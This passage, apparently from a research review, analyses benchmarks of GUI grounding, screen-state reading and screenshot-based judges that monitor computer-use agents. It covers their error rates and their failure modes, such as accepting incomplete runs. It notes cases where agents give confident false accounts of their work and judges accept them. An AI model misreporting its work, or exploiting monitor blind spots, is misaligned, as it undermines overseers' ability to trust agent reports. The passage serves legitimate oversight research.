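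A newer benchmark shows how badly using the wrong coordinate scale can distort a model's score. In *PointerBench*, Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026) told models to give their clicks in pixels on a 1024-by-768 image. Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and scored 3.1 percent. Converting the same answers to pixels raised its score to 78.1 percent. The same conversion raised Qwen3.8 Max from 2.8 to 55.4 percent.

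*GUI-Primitives* used code that handled different coordinate scales, and the researchers corrected for shrunken screenshots after noticing the problem. But their example doesn't quite fit their explanation. GPT-5 clicked at (662, 541) on a 3840-by-2160 screenshot, where the target ran from 1,774 to 2,113 across and from 1,586 to 1,618 down. *GUI-Primitives* attributes the miss to the image being shrunk to 1,024 pixels wide. Scaling the click up from that width puts it at about (2482, 2029), some 370 pixels too far right and 410 too low. A shrunken width of about 1,300 pixels would have put it on the target. The example comes from an early run on ScreenSpot-Pro, so it doesn't prove that the corrected results are wrong, but the correction needs an independent check.

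Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores are another reason for doubt. The published counts imply that it hit at most 14 percent of the targets on *GUI-Primitives*' real screenshots, but it scored 78.8 percent on PointerBench's screenshots of professional software. The tests differ in their instructions and targets, and the PointerBench models could reason first, whereas the *GUI-Primitives* prompt asked for coordinates only. Those differences could explain a large gap, but so could a coordinate fault. Plotting the off-target clicks over the screenshots would help show whether there was one, because a scaling fault shifts every click in a regular pattern.

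### Near misses that are not near

*GUI-Primitives* also reports a looser score, which accepts any click within two diagonals of the target's centre. By this measure, seven models scored 62 to 76 percent on artificial screens and 3 to 23 percent on real ones. The paper concludes that models narrowly miss the right element on artificial screens but choose the wrong element on real ones.

The scoring rule can produce much of that difference. A circle with a radius of two diagonals has at least 25 times the area of the target box. For the median artificial target, the circle would cover about a third of the screen, minus any part that falls outside the edges, while for the median real target it may cover little more than 1 percent. The rule is so generous that Llama-3.2-11B-Vision got a loose score of 61.6 percent on the artificial screens even though it clicked at or near the top-left corner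 on 46 percent of all items, apparently as a default.

Another test suggests that the artificial screens are partly predictable. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 22.0 percent with the right screenshots, and it still scored 14.8 percent when the researchers replaced each one with a screenshot from a different item with the same type of relation. The screens share a fixed layout, with a toolbar at the top and a list on the left, so a model can hit some targets by clicking where such items usually are.

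### Does the relation word confuse models?

One passage in *GUI-Primitives* attributes the errors to the relation word, based on how often models get both halves of a pair right. If a model with accuracy x had the same, independent chance of success on each half, it would get both right x² of the time. Nearly all the results were below x², so the paper concludes that models that succeed on "left of" tend to fail on "right of" because the word confuses them.

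A preference for one side of the screen would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model hits 30 percent of the targets on the left and 10 percent of those on the right. Its average accuracy is 20 percent, so the formula predicts that it will get both right 4 percent of the time. Even if the two answers are independent, the true figure is 30 percent of 10 percent, or 3 percent, so the model falls short of the prediction without confusing the two words.

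The models did have such a preference. Their clicks landed on a candidate 2.7 times as often when the target was on the left. Across all 19 models, about 23 percent of clicks hit the target for "left of" and 6 percent for "right of". If the answers were independent at those rates, both would be right about 1.5 percent of the time, while the formula gives 2.2 percent. One plausible source is the scarcity of right-hand buttons that Zhang and colleagues found in web data, although nobody has tested that link.

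The word still had an effect. When a click landed on a candidate, it was the right one 97.2 percent of the time for "left of" and 71.7 percent for "right of", both well above chance. *GUI-Primitives* acknowledges in its introduction that other causes contribute to the pattern and that interpreting it requires the analysis of candidates, which is hard to reconcile with attributing the pattern to the word alone.

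### Finer targets and newer models

Sacco and colleagues tested more recent models on 1,500 instructions about spreadsheets, documents and professional software. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average, at 83.2 percent. Success depended heavily on what the model had to click. Fable located 90.2 percent of words but only 70.4 percent of single characters and 64.7 percent of text-cursor positions, which may lie between two letters. Models that can find a word but not a position inside it probably have trouble with precision, although a click on the wrong letter could also mean that the model confused two similar letters.

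Spreadsheets show errors in choosing an item more clearly, since a wrong click inside the grid usually lands on another cell. UI-Venus-2-9B, a small model trained for grounding, found at least 89 percent of ordinary cells and headers, but it scored only 3.0 percent when the instruction gave a cell's position relative to another. The model can evidently see and click cells, so the failure must involve finding the reference cell, counting from it or binding the result to the right place. The published scores don't separate these steps. Not all models have this weakness, since Claude Opus 5 got 98.8 percent of the spreadsheet tasks right, including those with relative positions.

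In professional software, icons made up 38.0 percent of the targets but 57.3 percent of the failures, so models missed them about 2.2 times as often as other targets. Sacco and colleagues point to the difficulty of matching an intended action to the right icon. A model that can't identify what an icon means makes a recognition or reasoning error, and it may click a similar icon without mixing up their positions.

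### How much of the failure is binding

Sorted by the four kinds of error, the categories in these studies look like this.

| What went wrong | Study | Most likely kind of error | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on the other candidate | *GUI-Primitives* | Binding | Misunderstood relation, or a habit of clicking one side |
| Click on or near the landmark | *GUI-Primitives* | Unclear | Ignored relation, or a missed neighbour |
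| Almost the same click for both instructions | *GUI-Primitives* | Reasoning | Two candidates close together |
| Same default coordinate for many items | *GUI-Primitives* | None of the four | The model is not attempting the task |
| Coordinates on the wrong scale | *GUI-Primitives*, Sacco and colleagues | None of the four | Looks like a localisation error |
| Wrong control for an indirect instruction | Zhang and colleagues | Reasoning | Unfamiliar icon |
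| Right control, wrong coordinates | Zhang and colleagues | Localisation | Shrunken screenshot |
| Wrong icon | Sacco and colleagues | Recognition or reasoning | Binding between similar icons |
| Lower accuracy in one area of the screen | *ScreenHaystack* | Localisation | Uneven training data |

Clicks on the wrong candidate are the closest these studies come to a direct count of binding errors. In *GUI-Primitives*, these clicks make up about 3 percent of all failures. The share is lower for the strongest models on the 185-item subset, with 2 of 125 failures for Claude Opus 4.7 and 3 of 131 for GPT-5.

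The true share could be much higher, because a click on neither candidate may still land on a real control. In 28 percent of Opus's failures on the relevant items, the click was on or near the landmark. Probably not all of these were binding errors, since "near" allows a distance of one full diagonal and some of the clicks may be on blank space. But 28 percent isn't a firm upper limit either, because the researchers didn't report which controls the other clicks hit.

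A better test would first check that the model can find both items. *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li et al., 2026) describes the same control in several ways, such as by its appearance or its relation to another item. If a model can find a control by its appearance but clicks its neighbour when the instruction describes the control by its relation to another item, failing to see the control and giving inaccurate click coordinates become much less plausible explanations.

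On current evidence, binding errors account for a small part of the grounding failures that researchers can classify. In most of the rest, the model fails to find or hit either candidate. A monitor that checks screenshots doesn't have to produce coordinates, so its grounding score doesn't show whether it would read the screen correctly or match a status to the right row.

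## Reading the state of controls and changes between screenshots

A monitor must bind states to controls to identify which switch is on, which box is ticked and which window has the focus and will receive the next keystrokes. If it compares two screenshots, it must also bind each item in the first to the same item in the second. Suppose the service listing moves failed services to the top. When the mailer fails, it moves from the second line to the first, and backup drops to the second. A monitor that matches lines by position will find that the first line has changed from "running" to "failed" and wrongly report that backup has failed.

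### Finding a control and setting it

*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find a control and put it into an exact state. Each of its 2,209 instances is a single screenshot from a desktop, web or mobile interface. The model gives one point for the control's location and another for where to act, for example to switch notifications on or set the volume to 77.7 percent. The researchers drew one box around the whole control and another around the part that changes its state. They also drew both boxes for the control in its target state, and a model gets credit for the exact state if its second point falls in the matching target-state box. The table shows averages across the three platforms.

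| Model | Found the control | Hit the working part | Reached the exact state |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGround-7B | 53.0% | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 42.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.8% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

UGround-7B had the best exact-state score on any platform, 32.8 percent on web pages. All eight models tested are old. The last column adds little because it matches the one before it for six of them. No software carried out the clicks, so the score depends only on where a click would have landed.

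These scores are weak evidence of whether models can read a control's state, because the default prompt names the control, its current state and its target state. A model can therefore score just as well without being able to tell whether a switch is on.

Imprecise clicks probably explain more of the failures than misbinding does. When Gemini-2.5-Flash received a written description of the target, its exact-state score rose by at most 0.3 points on any platform. A suggested box around the target raised the score by 8.5 to 12.9 points. If the model had been choosing the wrong control, the description should have helped, since it covered the target's appearance and its neighbours. But Gemini wrote the description itself, so it may have described the wrong control.

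The scores for individual controls should be read with caution. Gemini found 69.4 percent of checkboxes but hit the working part of only 22.2 percent, which is consistent with imprecise clicking on small targets. But all eight models in that breakdown scored exactly zero on date pickers and dropdown lists, even at finding them. Ji and colleagues treat these zeros as a persistent weakness, but missing data seems a more likely explanation.

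### Switches that are already on

A test of state reading has to include cases where the right action is to do nothing. *See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) pairs each switch or checkbox with two opposite instructions, such as turning notifications on and turning them off. One requires a click, and for the other the agent should report that the task is already complete.

All nine agents tended to click regardless of the control's state. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always chose to click when a click was needed, but only about 20 percent of those clicks hit the control. Each of the three got less than 40 percent of all instructions right. Qwen2-VL-72B did best, at 66.4 percent, but it was also one of the two models that labelled the data, so some of its mistakes may count as correct answers. The researchers checked 200 labels by hand and found that the state was right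 in 91 percent of them.

An agent that mistakes a neighbouring switch's state for that of the target switch will sometimes click needlessly and sometimes fail to click when it should. If neighbours are on about as often as off, the two mistakes should be about equally common. The agents' mistakes were mostly needless clicks, so a habit of treating every instruction as a request to act explains them better than misbinding. The published scores can't settle this because they aren't reported separately for switches whose neighbours are in the same state and switches whose neighbours are in the opposite state.

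### Misreading the screen during a task

In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) looked at how often such mistakes occur in complete tasks. They define "visual state misunderstanding" as misreading the visible screen, for example by treating a dialog as open when it is not or misidentifying the selected object. A language model labelled the failures of an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini, using the agent's actions, screenshots and stated reasons.

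The label for misreading the screen applied to 73.1 percent of 316 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and to 45.1 percent of individual actions in AgentNetBench, which compares each action with a recorded one. The two rates are not comparable, because an OSWorld task gets the label if the agent misread the screen even once in up to 50 steps. A task could have several labels. "Cognitive failure", which covers mistakes about the goal or the next step, applied to 82.6 percent of the OSWorld tasks, so at least 55.7 percent had both labels.

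The category includes some binding errors, but the study doesn't count them separately. In one example, the agent states that an image is selected when the selected object is a text placeholder, so it has attached a real state to the wrong object. In another, it enters a formula in the "Total Hours" column instead of "Total Earned". It may have bound the heading to the wrong column, but a stray click could have the same result. An agent that treats a menu as open when no menu is open has made a different mistake, perhaps by assuming that its last click worked.

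The researchers gave the agent small image crops from earlier successful runs and a checker that blocked actions when it detected an error. Visual state misunderstanding fell from 73.1 to 32.3 percent of tasks, but the success rate rose only from 18.3 to 27.2 percent. In most of the tasks where the misreading disappeared, the agent must still have failed for another reason.

### Noticing what changed

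To follow an item from one screenshot to the next, a model first has to notice that something changed. In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to list the differences between two screenshots of a web page. In 3,900 pairs, one element differed in a single property, such as its colour, border or wording. Another 500 pairs were identical, to test whether models report changes that aren't there.

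| Model | Real changes found | Identical pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 98.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4% | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 99.6% |

The strongest models rarely reported a change that had not happened, but they missed most of the real ones. Many of the changes were slight adjustments of style that a monitor could safely ignore, such as changes in line height. Half the models found no more than 4 percent of those. On changes of wording, which would include a change from "running" to "failed", Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 70.3 percent. The number of changed pixels did not reliably predict which kinds of change the models would find.

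Missed changes best explain these results. A model that noticed a change but attached it to the wrong element would probably also be scored as missing it, so some of the misses may be binding errors. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs in which nothing outside the chosen element changed, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when a list is reordered.

### Putting screenshots in order

In *Desktop-Delta Bench*, Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) tested whether models can reconstruct what happened between screenshots. They recorded people doing 50 office tasks on a Linux desktop and built two tests from the recordings. *EvoGUI* (2026) applies similar tests to recordings of web browsing.

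In the ordering test, the model receives three shuffled screenshots and has to put them in chronological order. In 358 of the 463 items, all three come from one recording. In the other 105, one is a decoy from a different recording, and the model has to reject it before ordering the remaining two. The model isn't told whether there is a decoy, so random guessing would be right 8.3 percent of the time.

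Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best score without a decoy, 65.1 percent, at its medium reasoning setting and without a task description. With a decoy and the task description, it scored 65.7 percent. The table shows each model with the task description, at its higher reasoning setting or token budget. The last column is calculated from the two before it, and random guessing would score 50 percent in that column.

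| Model | Three in order, no decoy | Decoy spotted | Decoy spotted and other two in order | Order right once decoy spotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.0% | 96.2% | 64.8% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.5% | 92.4% | 54.3% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.7% | 97.1% | 51.4% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 54.3% | 33.3% | 61% |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.9% | 87.6% | 46.7% | 53% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.6% | 27.6% | 15.2% | 55% |
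| Holo3.1-35B-A3B | 28.2% | 21.0% | 13.3% | 64% |
| GLM-4.6V | 24.9% | 81.0% | 41.9% | 52% |

Claude Opus 4.8 spotted 102 of the 105 decoys but put the other two screenshots in the right order in only 54 of those cases, barely better than chance. The pairs left after removing a decoy may be unusually hard, since the model ordered about 72 percent of pairs correctly across the whole test. Even so, recognising that a screenshot belongs to a run is clearly a different skill from working out when it was taken.

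The scores may also be too high, because the researchers allowed up to three retries per item and kept the best result. If they chose the best of three answers, rather than retrying only after a technical fault, guessing would score about 23 percent instead of 8.3 percent.

A model can get the order wrong because it missed a change, attached an edit to the wrong document, or saw both states but misjudged which came first. The answers alone don't show which, but scores for different kinds of recording give a hint. Without the task description, Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 63.8 percent overall, 62.9 percent on recordings that depended on choosing the right file or version, and 72.5 percent on those that involved keeping track of several items. The last two scores should both have been low if it often confused similar items. Its lowest score, 47.7 percent, was on recordings in which a correction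 or late update changed the task midway. Poor inference about the order of events therefore seems a better explanation than misbinding, although these categories describe whole recordings and not the particular screenshots in each test item.

Some weaker models may not have been comparing the screenshots at all. In 38 to 46 percent of their wrong answers, GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 repeated the order in which they received the images. They gave the reverse order in no more than 5.5 percent of them.

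### Recovering an action from its effect

In the second test, the model receives screenshots taken just before and just after one action, and must identify whether the person clicked, dragged, scrolled, typed or pressed a key command. It must also give details, such as the text typed or the position of the click. A judge that infers actions from adjacent screenshots needs the same ability.

The main score is the average F1 over the five types of action. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.80, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.78, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each scored between 0.75 and 0.76. The four open models scored between 0.48 and 0.63. Always answering "click" would score 0.17.

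Accuracy depended heavily on how much evidence an action left on the screen. Opus recovered the exact text in 84.4 percent of typing actions, but no model identified the exact key command more than 46.4 percent of the time or recognised more than 63.4 percent of drags. The failures on key commands are probably due to missed changes or poor inference, since a shortcut may change little on the screen and can have the same effect as a menu click. Misbinding is a less natural explanation for mistaking one type of action for another.

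Binding errors could explain clicks attributed to the wrong item, but the position scores are too coarse to show this. Pillai and colleagues report accuracy at margins of 1 to 20 percent of the screen's diagonal. On a 1920-by-1080 screen, 1 percent is 22 pixels, more than the height of a terminal line, so a model could place a click on the wrong service and still be within the margin.

The test is also easier than following an ordinary recording, because human reviewers kept only the screenshot pairs that supported a single answer, discarding 43 percent of the candidates.

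### State that no screenshot contains

Pillai and colleagues point out that a saved file and an unsaved one may differ by one character in the title bar. Sometimes the screen doesn't show the difference at all. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) includes 800 pairs of runs that reach the same visible screen with different hidden states. For example, the clipboard may hold different text, or a deadline may have passed in only one of the runs, so the same next action has different results. A monitor that receives only the screenshot can't avoid wrong predictions in these cases by reading more carefully, because the errors aren't perceptual.

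### From single steps to whole runs

Raising one of these scores to the 20th power to estimate how often a model would follow a 20-step run without a mistake works only if mistakes in different steps are independent, which none of these studies shows. Choi and colleagues give a reason to expect that mistakes are not independent, because an agent that misreads its situation bases its next actions on the mistake. In one of their cases, an agent misclicked the Play button in a video player, assumed that the video had started, and ended the task.

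If mistakes cluster in this way, as Gemini-3-Flash's did when it copied colour grids, more runs will be error-free than multiplication predicts. Later screenshots can also reveal an earlier mistake, which the model may then correct. The error rate for whole runs therefore has to be measured on whole runs.

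## How often screenshot judges are wrong, and how much of it is misreading

A judge gives one verdict on a whole run, so its error rate already reflects whether mistakes cluster or cancel out across steps. Researchers measure that rate by comparing the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the same runs. The verdicts cover whether the agent did its task, not whether it did any harm.

### Measuring a judge

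Suppose an agent tries to restart the failed mailer in 100 separate runs, and the restart works in 50 of them.

| | Judge accepts the run | Judge rejects the run |
|---|---|---|
| Restart worked | 45 | 5 |
| Restart failed | 10 | 40 |

The judge has made 10 wrong acceptances and 5 wrong rejections. Researchers summarise such a table with several measures.

| Measure | What it tells | In the example |
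|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 85 / 100 = 85% |
| Precision | Share of accepted runs that really worked | 45 / 55 = 82% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of rejected runs that really failed | 40 / 45 = 89% |
| Recall | Share of working runs that the judge accepted | 45 / 50 = 90% |
| Specificity | Share of failed runs that the judge rejected | 40 / 50 = 80% |

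Accuracy can flatter a judge when most runs end the same way. If 90 of the 100 restarts had worked, a judge that accepted everything would be 90 percent accurate without looking at a single screenshot. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the judge accepts 55 percent of runs and half of all runs worked, so chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.7. The judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

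### One judge's errors, sorted by cause

*CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest early breakdown of why judges go wrong. It uses 272 runs by seven agents on OSWorld's desktop tasks, and human annotators marked 139 as successes. The selection favoured moderately difficult tasks and runs of fewer than 25 steps.

GLM-4.5V-106B, an open model, was the best of the seven models tested as judges. It ran with two prompts. With the stricter one, it had to check the run step by step, find the first error and point out redundant steps. With the other, it had to describe each screenshot and then decide only whether the task had succeeded. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

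| Prompt | Precision | Negative predictive value | Accuracy | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 82.9% | 77.6% | 80.1% | 22 | 32 |
| More lenient | 76.8% | 90.4% | 82.0% | 39 | 10 |

The model and the runs were the same in both rows, but the balance between the two kinds of mistake reversed, so many of the verdicts must have depended on how strict the judge was told to be. The prompts may also have changed what the model read. Only the lenient prompt asked for a description of every screenshot, and Shi found that models use the text in an image better after transcribing it.

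The researchers then sorted 53 errors that the judge made with the stricter prompt, nearly all of the 54 implied by the rates above.

| Cause | Errors | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19 | 35.8% | Saw that the decimal separator was set correctly, then argued itself out of it |
| Visual understanding | 16 | 30.2% | Overlooked that strike-through formatting stopped a few characters short |
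| Action understanding | 9 | 17.0% | Thought the agent had not confirmed a dialog when it had clicked "OK" |
| Missing knowledge | 8 | 15.1% | Did not know that Ubuntu has separate settings for larger text and for magnifying the screen |
| Missing evidence | 1 | 1.9% | Could not check a compressed image's file size, which no screenshot showed |

The strike-through example is a missed detail, because the judge attached the formatting to the right line but didn't notice where it ended. Calling it a binding error would mean treating each character as a separate item, and nothing in the description suggests that the judge saw the last few characters as struck through. It looks more like the small style changes that most models missed in *DiffSpot*.

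Action errors arose because the judge had to infer each action from consecutive screenshots. Some could be binding errors, as when a judge sees that a dialog has closed and credits the click to "Cancel" instead of "OK". A missed change or a bad inference would explain the published example equally well. Lin and colleagues report that marking the click's coordinates on the screenshot greatly reduces such errors, but they give no figure.

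Visual errors were therefore common but not the largest group. With only 53 errors in total, the uncertainty from sampling alone puts the visual share anywhere from about 20 to 44 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Each error was also counted under only one cause, so if a judge misread a screenshot and then reasoned badly about it, only one of the two mistakes appears.

### Gaining precision by abstaining

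Lin and colleagues also combined three judges into an ensemble that gave a verdict only when all three agreed. Two were GLM-4.5V-106B, one with each of its two prompts, and the third was Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the stricter prompt. Precision rose to 89.8 percent and negative predictive value to 93.3 percent.

The published rates imply that the ensemble decided 178 of the 272 runs and abstained on the other 94. It was right on 163 (91.6 percent) of the runs it decided. A majority vote among the same three judges decided every run but made about 46 errors, compared with the ensemble's 15.

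The ensemble doesn't read screenshots any better than its members. On the 178 runs where all three judges agreed, each one alone was just as accurate. If the ensemble reused the answers from the single-judge test, GLM-4.5V-106B with the stricter prompt was right on about 55 of the other 94 runs, or 59 percent. Disagreement among the judges therefore identifies runs on which a single judge is not much better than chance, and those runs can be sent to a person or discarded. It can't reveal the 15 errors that all three judges shared.

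Judging single steps was harder. The researchers labelled 346 important actions, choosing bad ones that looked reasonable. No single judge got more than 67.9 percent right. The best step-level ensemble had a precision of 81.7 percent, but it abstained on more than half of the steps.

### What newer judges get wrong

Judges have improved since then. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs (440 successes and 579 failures) from the web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, some of them 100 steps long. Each judge received the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's actions and stated reasons for the entire run. The team also picked out 284 hard runs, mostly ones that its human annotators had at first disagreed on.

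| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Failed runs caught | Accuracy, hard runs | Hard failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 86.2% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0% | 54.9% | 31.4% | 2.5% |

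About 70 percent of the hard runs were failures, so a judge that rejected every run would match Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy on them. But it would also reject all the successful runs, while Opus accepted 69.8 percent of those. More capable models have come out since the test.

Sun and colleagues sorted the wrong verdicts into six classes. A vision-language model assigned the classes and people checked them.

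| Verdict | Class | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptance | Task incomplete | The run stopped short of the goal |
| Wrong acceptance | Wrong action | The agent used the wrong target or operation, but the record looked plausible |
| Wrong acceptance | Error suppressed | Something went wrong midway and left no trace at the end |
| Wrong rejection | Strict on path | The agent reached the goal by an unexpected route |
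| Wrong rejection | Strict on deviation | The judge took detours for failure |
| Wrong rejection | Ambiguous completion | The final screen did not clearly confirm success |

Accepting an incomplete task was the most common mistake of every judge and accounted for two-thirds of all errors. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by about three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. The other two classes of wrong acceptance, "wrong action" and "error suppressed", together made up only about 8 percent of errors.

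The classes describe what the judge got wrong about the run, not why, so binding errors can appear outside the "wrong action" class. Suppose the agent never got the mailer running, but the judge accepted the run because it took "running" from the next row. That binding error would count as "task incomplete", so the 8 percent is not an upper limit on binding errors. A "wrong action" error also need not involve misreading. If the agent restarted backup instead of the mailer, a judge could read the screen perfectly and still approve the run because the agent's final message said that everything was fixed.

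### Whether judges rely on the screenshots

Experiments in the same study suggest that many wrong acceptances begin with the agent's text. When Sun and colleagues removed the written record of actions and reasons, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7 percent of verdicts changed. Removing only the reasons lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6 percent of verdicts. Showing the last three screenshots instead of five, or the first and the last two, changed accuracy by less than half a point.

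In one example, the task required the agent to run "git status" in a terminal. The command and its output never appeared on the screen, but the judge gave more weight to the agent's account of its own work. A judge that fails in this way has accepted a claim without finding evidence for it, rather than attached something to the wrong row.

The results don't support the team's conclusion that visual inputs barely affect the verdict. The experiments changed which screenshots the judges saw and, in a separate test, varied the number from one to sixteen, but no reported setting removed them all. The final screenshot may contain most of what a judge needs. Adding earlier ones would then make little difference, even if the judge relied heavily on the last.

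Although the averages stayed stable, each change of screenshots flipped 5 to 7 percent of individual verdicts. When a judge saw the same input again, with some randomness in its answers, 6 to 9 percent flipped, so randomness alone could explain most of the flips seen when the screenshots changed.

Sun and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model as a judge, first on about 97,000 example verdicts and then by rewarding correct verdicts on some 3,100 difficult runs. Over both stages, the share of failed runs it caught rose from 59.9 to 86.0 percent, while the share of successes it accepted fell from 98.9 to 86.6 percent. The second stage produced the larger improvement on the hard runs, even though the researchers kept the vision encoder fixed during it. Much of the original leniency must therefore have come from how the model used the evidence, not from what its encoder failed to capture.

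Reading the screen still seems to matter on difficult runs. Human annotators had tagged each failed run with the agent's mistakes. On the hard set, judges were worst at catching failures where the agent had misperceived the screen, next worst when it had carried out a sound plan imprecisely, and better when it had planned or reasoned badly. An agent that misperceives the screen usually writes a confident but wrong description of it. In one case, an agent looking up a company's Beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market, misread both the figure and the period it covered. A judge could approve such a run by relying on the description or by misreading the page in the same way, and we couldn't tell which from the verdict alone.

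Strong judges also tended to fail on the same runs. The kappa between pairs of top judges was about 0.71, and a majority vote among the best three scored only about one point higher than the best judge alone. But on 99 percent of the runs, at least one of the 27 judges was right, so very few runs were impossible to judge from the evidence supplied.

### How well judges agree with people

Human verdicts are an imperfect standard. In *OSReward*, three annotators independently labelled each of 1,128 runs. All three agreed on 75 percent of the runs, and pairs of annotators agreed 83.3 percent of the time on average. Senior reviewers settled the disputed runs, and the team dropped 109 runs with quality problems. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the final labels more often than pairs of annotators had initially matched each other, although the cleaner final set made its task easier.

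*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a GPT-5.2 judge for web tasks designed around the problem of finding evidence. The verifier writes a list of criteria from the task before it sees the run. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones closely. It scores the run once from the agent's text and once with the screenshots, and treats a difference between the two scores as a sign that the agent may have made something up.

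On 140 runs that the researchers had labelled, the verifier wrongly accepted about 1 percent of failures and wrongly rejected 32 percent of successes. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.64. WebVoyager, an existing judge, reached 0.43 with the same GPT-5.2 model, so the procedure made a large difference. The verifier's scores are probably too favourable, because the researchers had also used these runs to refine it over many versions.

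A second set of 106 runs, labelled by outside annotators, is a better test. The annotators first gave their verdicts without seeing the verifier's, then saw its verdict and reasons and could change their own.

| Comparison of verdicts on the task's outcome | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier and people who had not seen its verdict | 79% | 0.39 |
| Verifier and people who had seen its verdict | 91% | 0.63 |
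| Two people who had not seen the verdict | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Two people who had seen the verdict | 82.5% | 0.53 |

Rosset and colleagues' verifier has a kappa of 0.39 with people's independent labels, well below the 0.57 between two people. It rejected 62 percent of the runs that people had independently called successes. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but their main figure, a kappa of 0.58 averaged over three runs of the verifier, uses labels that people gave after seeing its verdict.

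People may have changed their verdicts because they deferred to the verifier, or because it showed them real failures they had missed. The second explanation has some support, since 31 of the 34 outcome verdicts that changed went from success to failure. One annotator described a run in which the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions. The agent set the filters correctly but chose the wrong car, even though a cheaper one was visible in the results. The annotator had approved the run because the method looked sound.

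If an annotator and a judge both overlook the cheaper car, the benchmark scores the judge as correct, so it can miss some of the errors that come from reading a crowded list. A sample from another benchmark suggests that wrong labels are fairly common. An expert on Rosset's team reviewed 30 completed runs that annotators had called successes and disagreed with 8 of the labels.

The team's classification of failures doesn't isolate binding errors either, and it covers the agents' mistakes, not the verifier's. Misreading a page could be classified as a contradiction between the output and the evidence, or as a computational mistake, a category that includes misreading. In one run, the verifier flagged an agent's "Caron" for "Cardon", which is a recognition error. In another, the agent reported an improvement of 6.2 percent where the page showed 2.8 percent. The agent could have taken the number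 from elsewhere on the page, misread it or invented it, and the classification doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### Smaller audits

Judges can appear much more accurate when each question is narrower. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL-Plus to check intermediate goals, such as whether the right file was open. On 518 of these checkpoints from 100 tasks, the model's agreement with the consensus of two annotators gave a kappa of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for the final verdicts. If about half of the checkpoints had been met, a kappa of 0.87 would mean roughly 35 disagreements out of 518.

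These figures are hard to reconcile with *OSReward*, where the related Qwen3-VL-235B judged 45 percent of failed runs successful. Its results imply a kappa of about 0.5. The choice of runs may explain much of the gap. Few agents completed the WindowsWorld tasks, and many stopped at an early checkpoint, so a large share of the failures may have been obvious. Checkpoints also specify what the judge should look for, which the instruction for a whole task may not. The audit's error cases include hidden windows, and missing a window because it is hidden is a lack of evidence, not a binding error.

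Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) found a larger role for perception in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Agents for Computer Use*. Their judge chooses among several runs of the same task by comparing written descriptions of them. False descriptions caused 8 of the 12 remaining failures in their analysis. One description left out a minus sign, which is a missed detail or a recognition error. The sample is tiny. A system that turns screenshots into text before judging them may also be especially prone to such mistakes, because the judge can't recover a detail that the description omits.

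### The most that binding errors could explain

None of these studies counts binding errors separately. They differ in what else they allow a reader to rule out.

| Judge | Data | Accuracy or agreement | Share of visual errors | Can binding be isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V-106B, stricter prompt | 272 desktop runs, Lin and colleagues | 80.1% | 30.2% of 53 errors | No, but visual errors set a limit |
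| Unanimous ensemble | The same 272 runs | 91.6% of the 178 it decided | Not reported | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,019 runs on four platforms, Sun and colleagues | 89.7% | Not reported | No, the classes describe the run and not the cause |
| Universal Verifier | 106 web runs, Rosset and colleagues | 79% with independent labels | Not reported | No, the causes cover only the agents' errors |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 518 checkpoints, Li and colleagues | Kappa 0.87 | Not reported | No |

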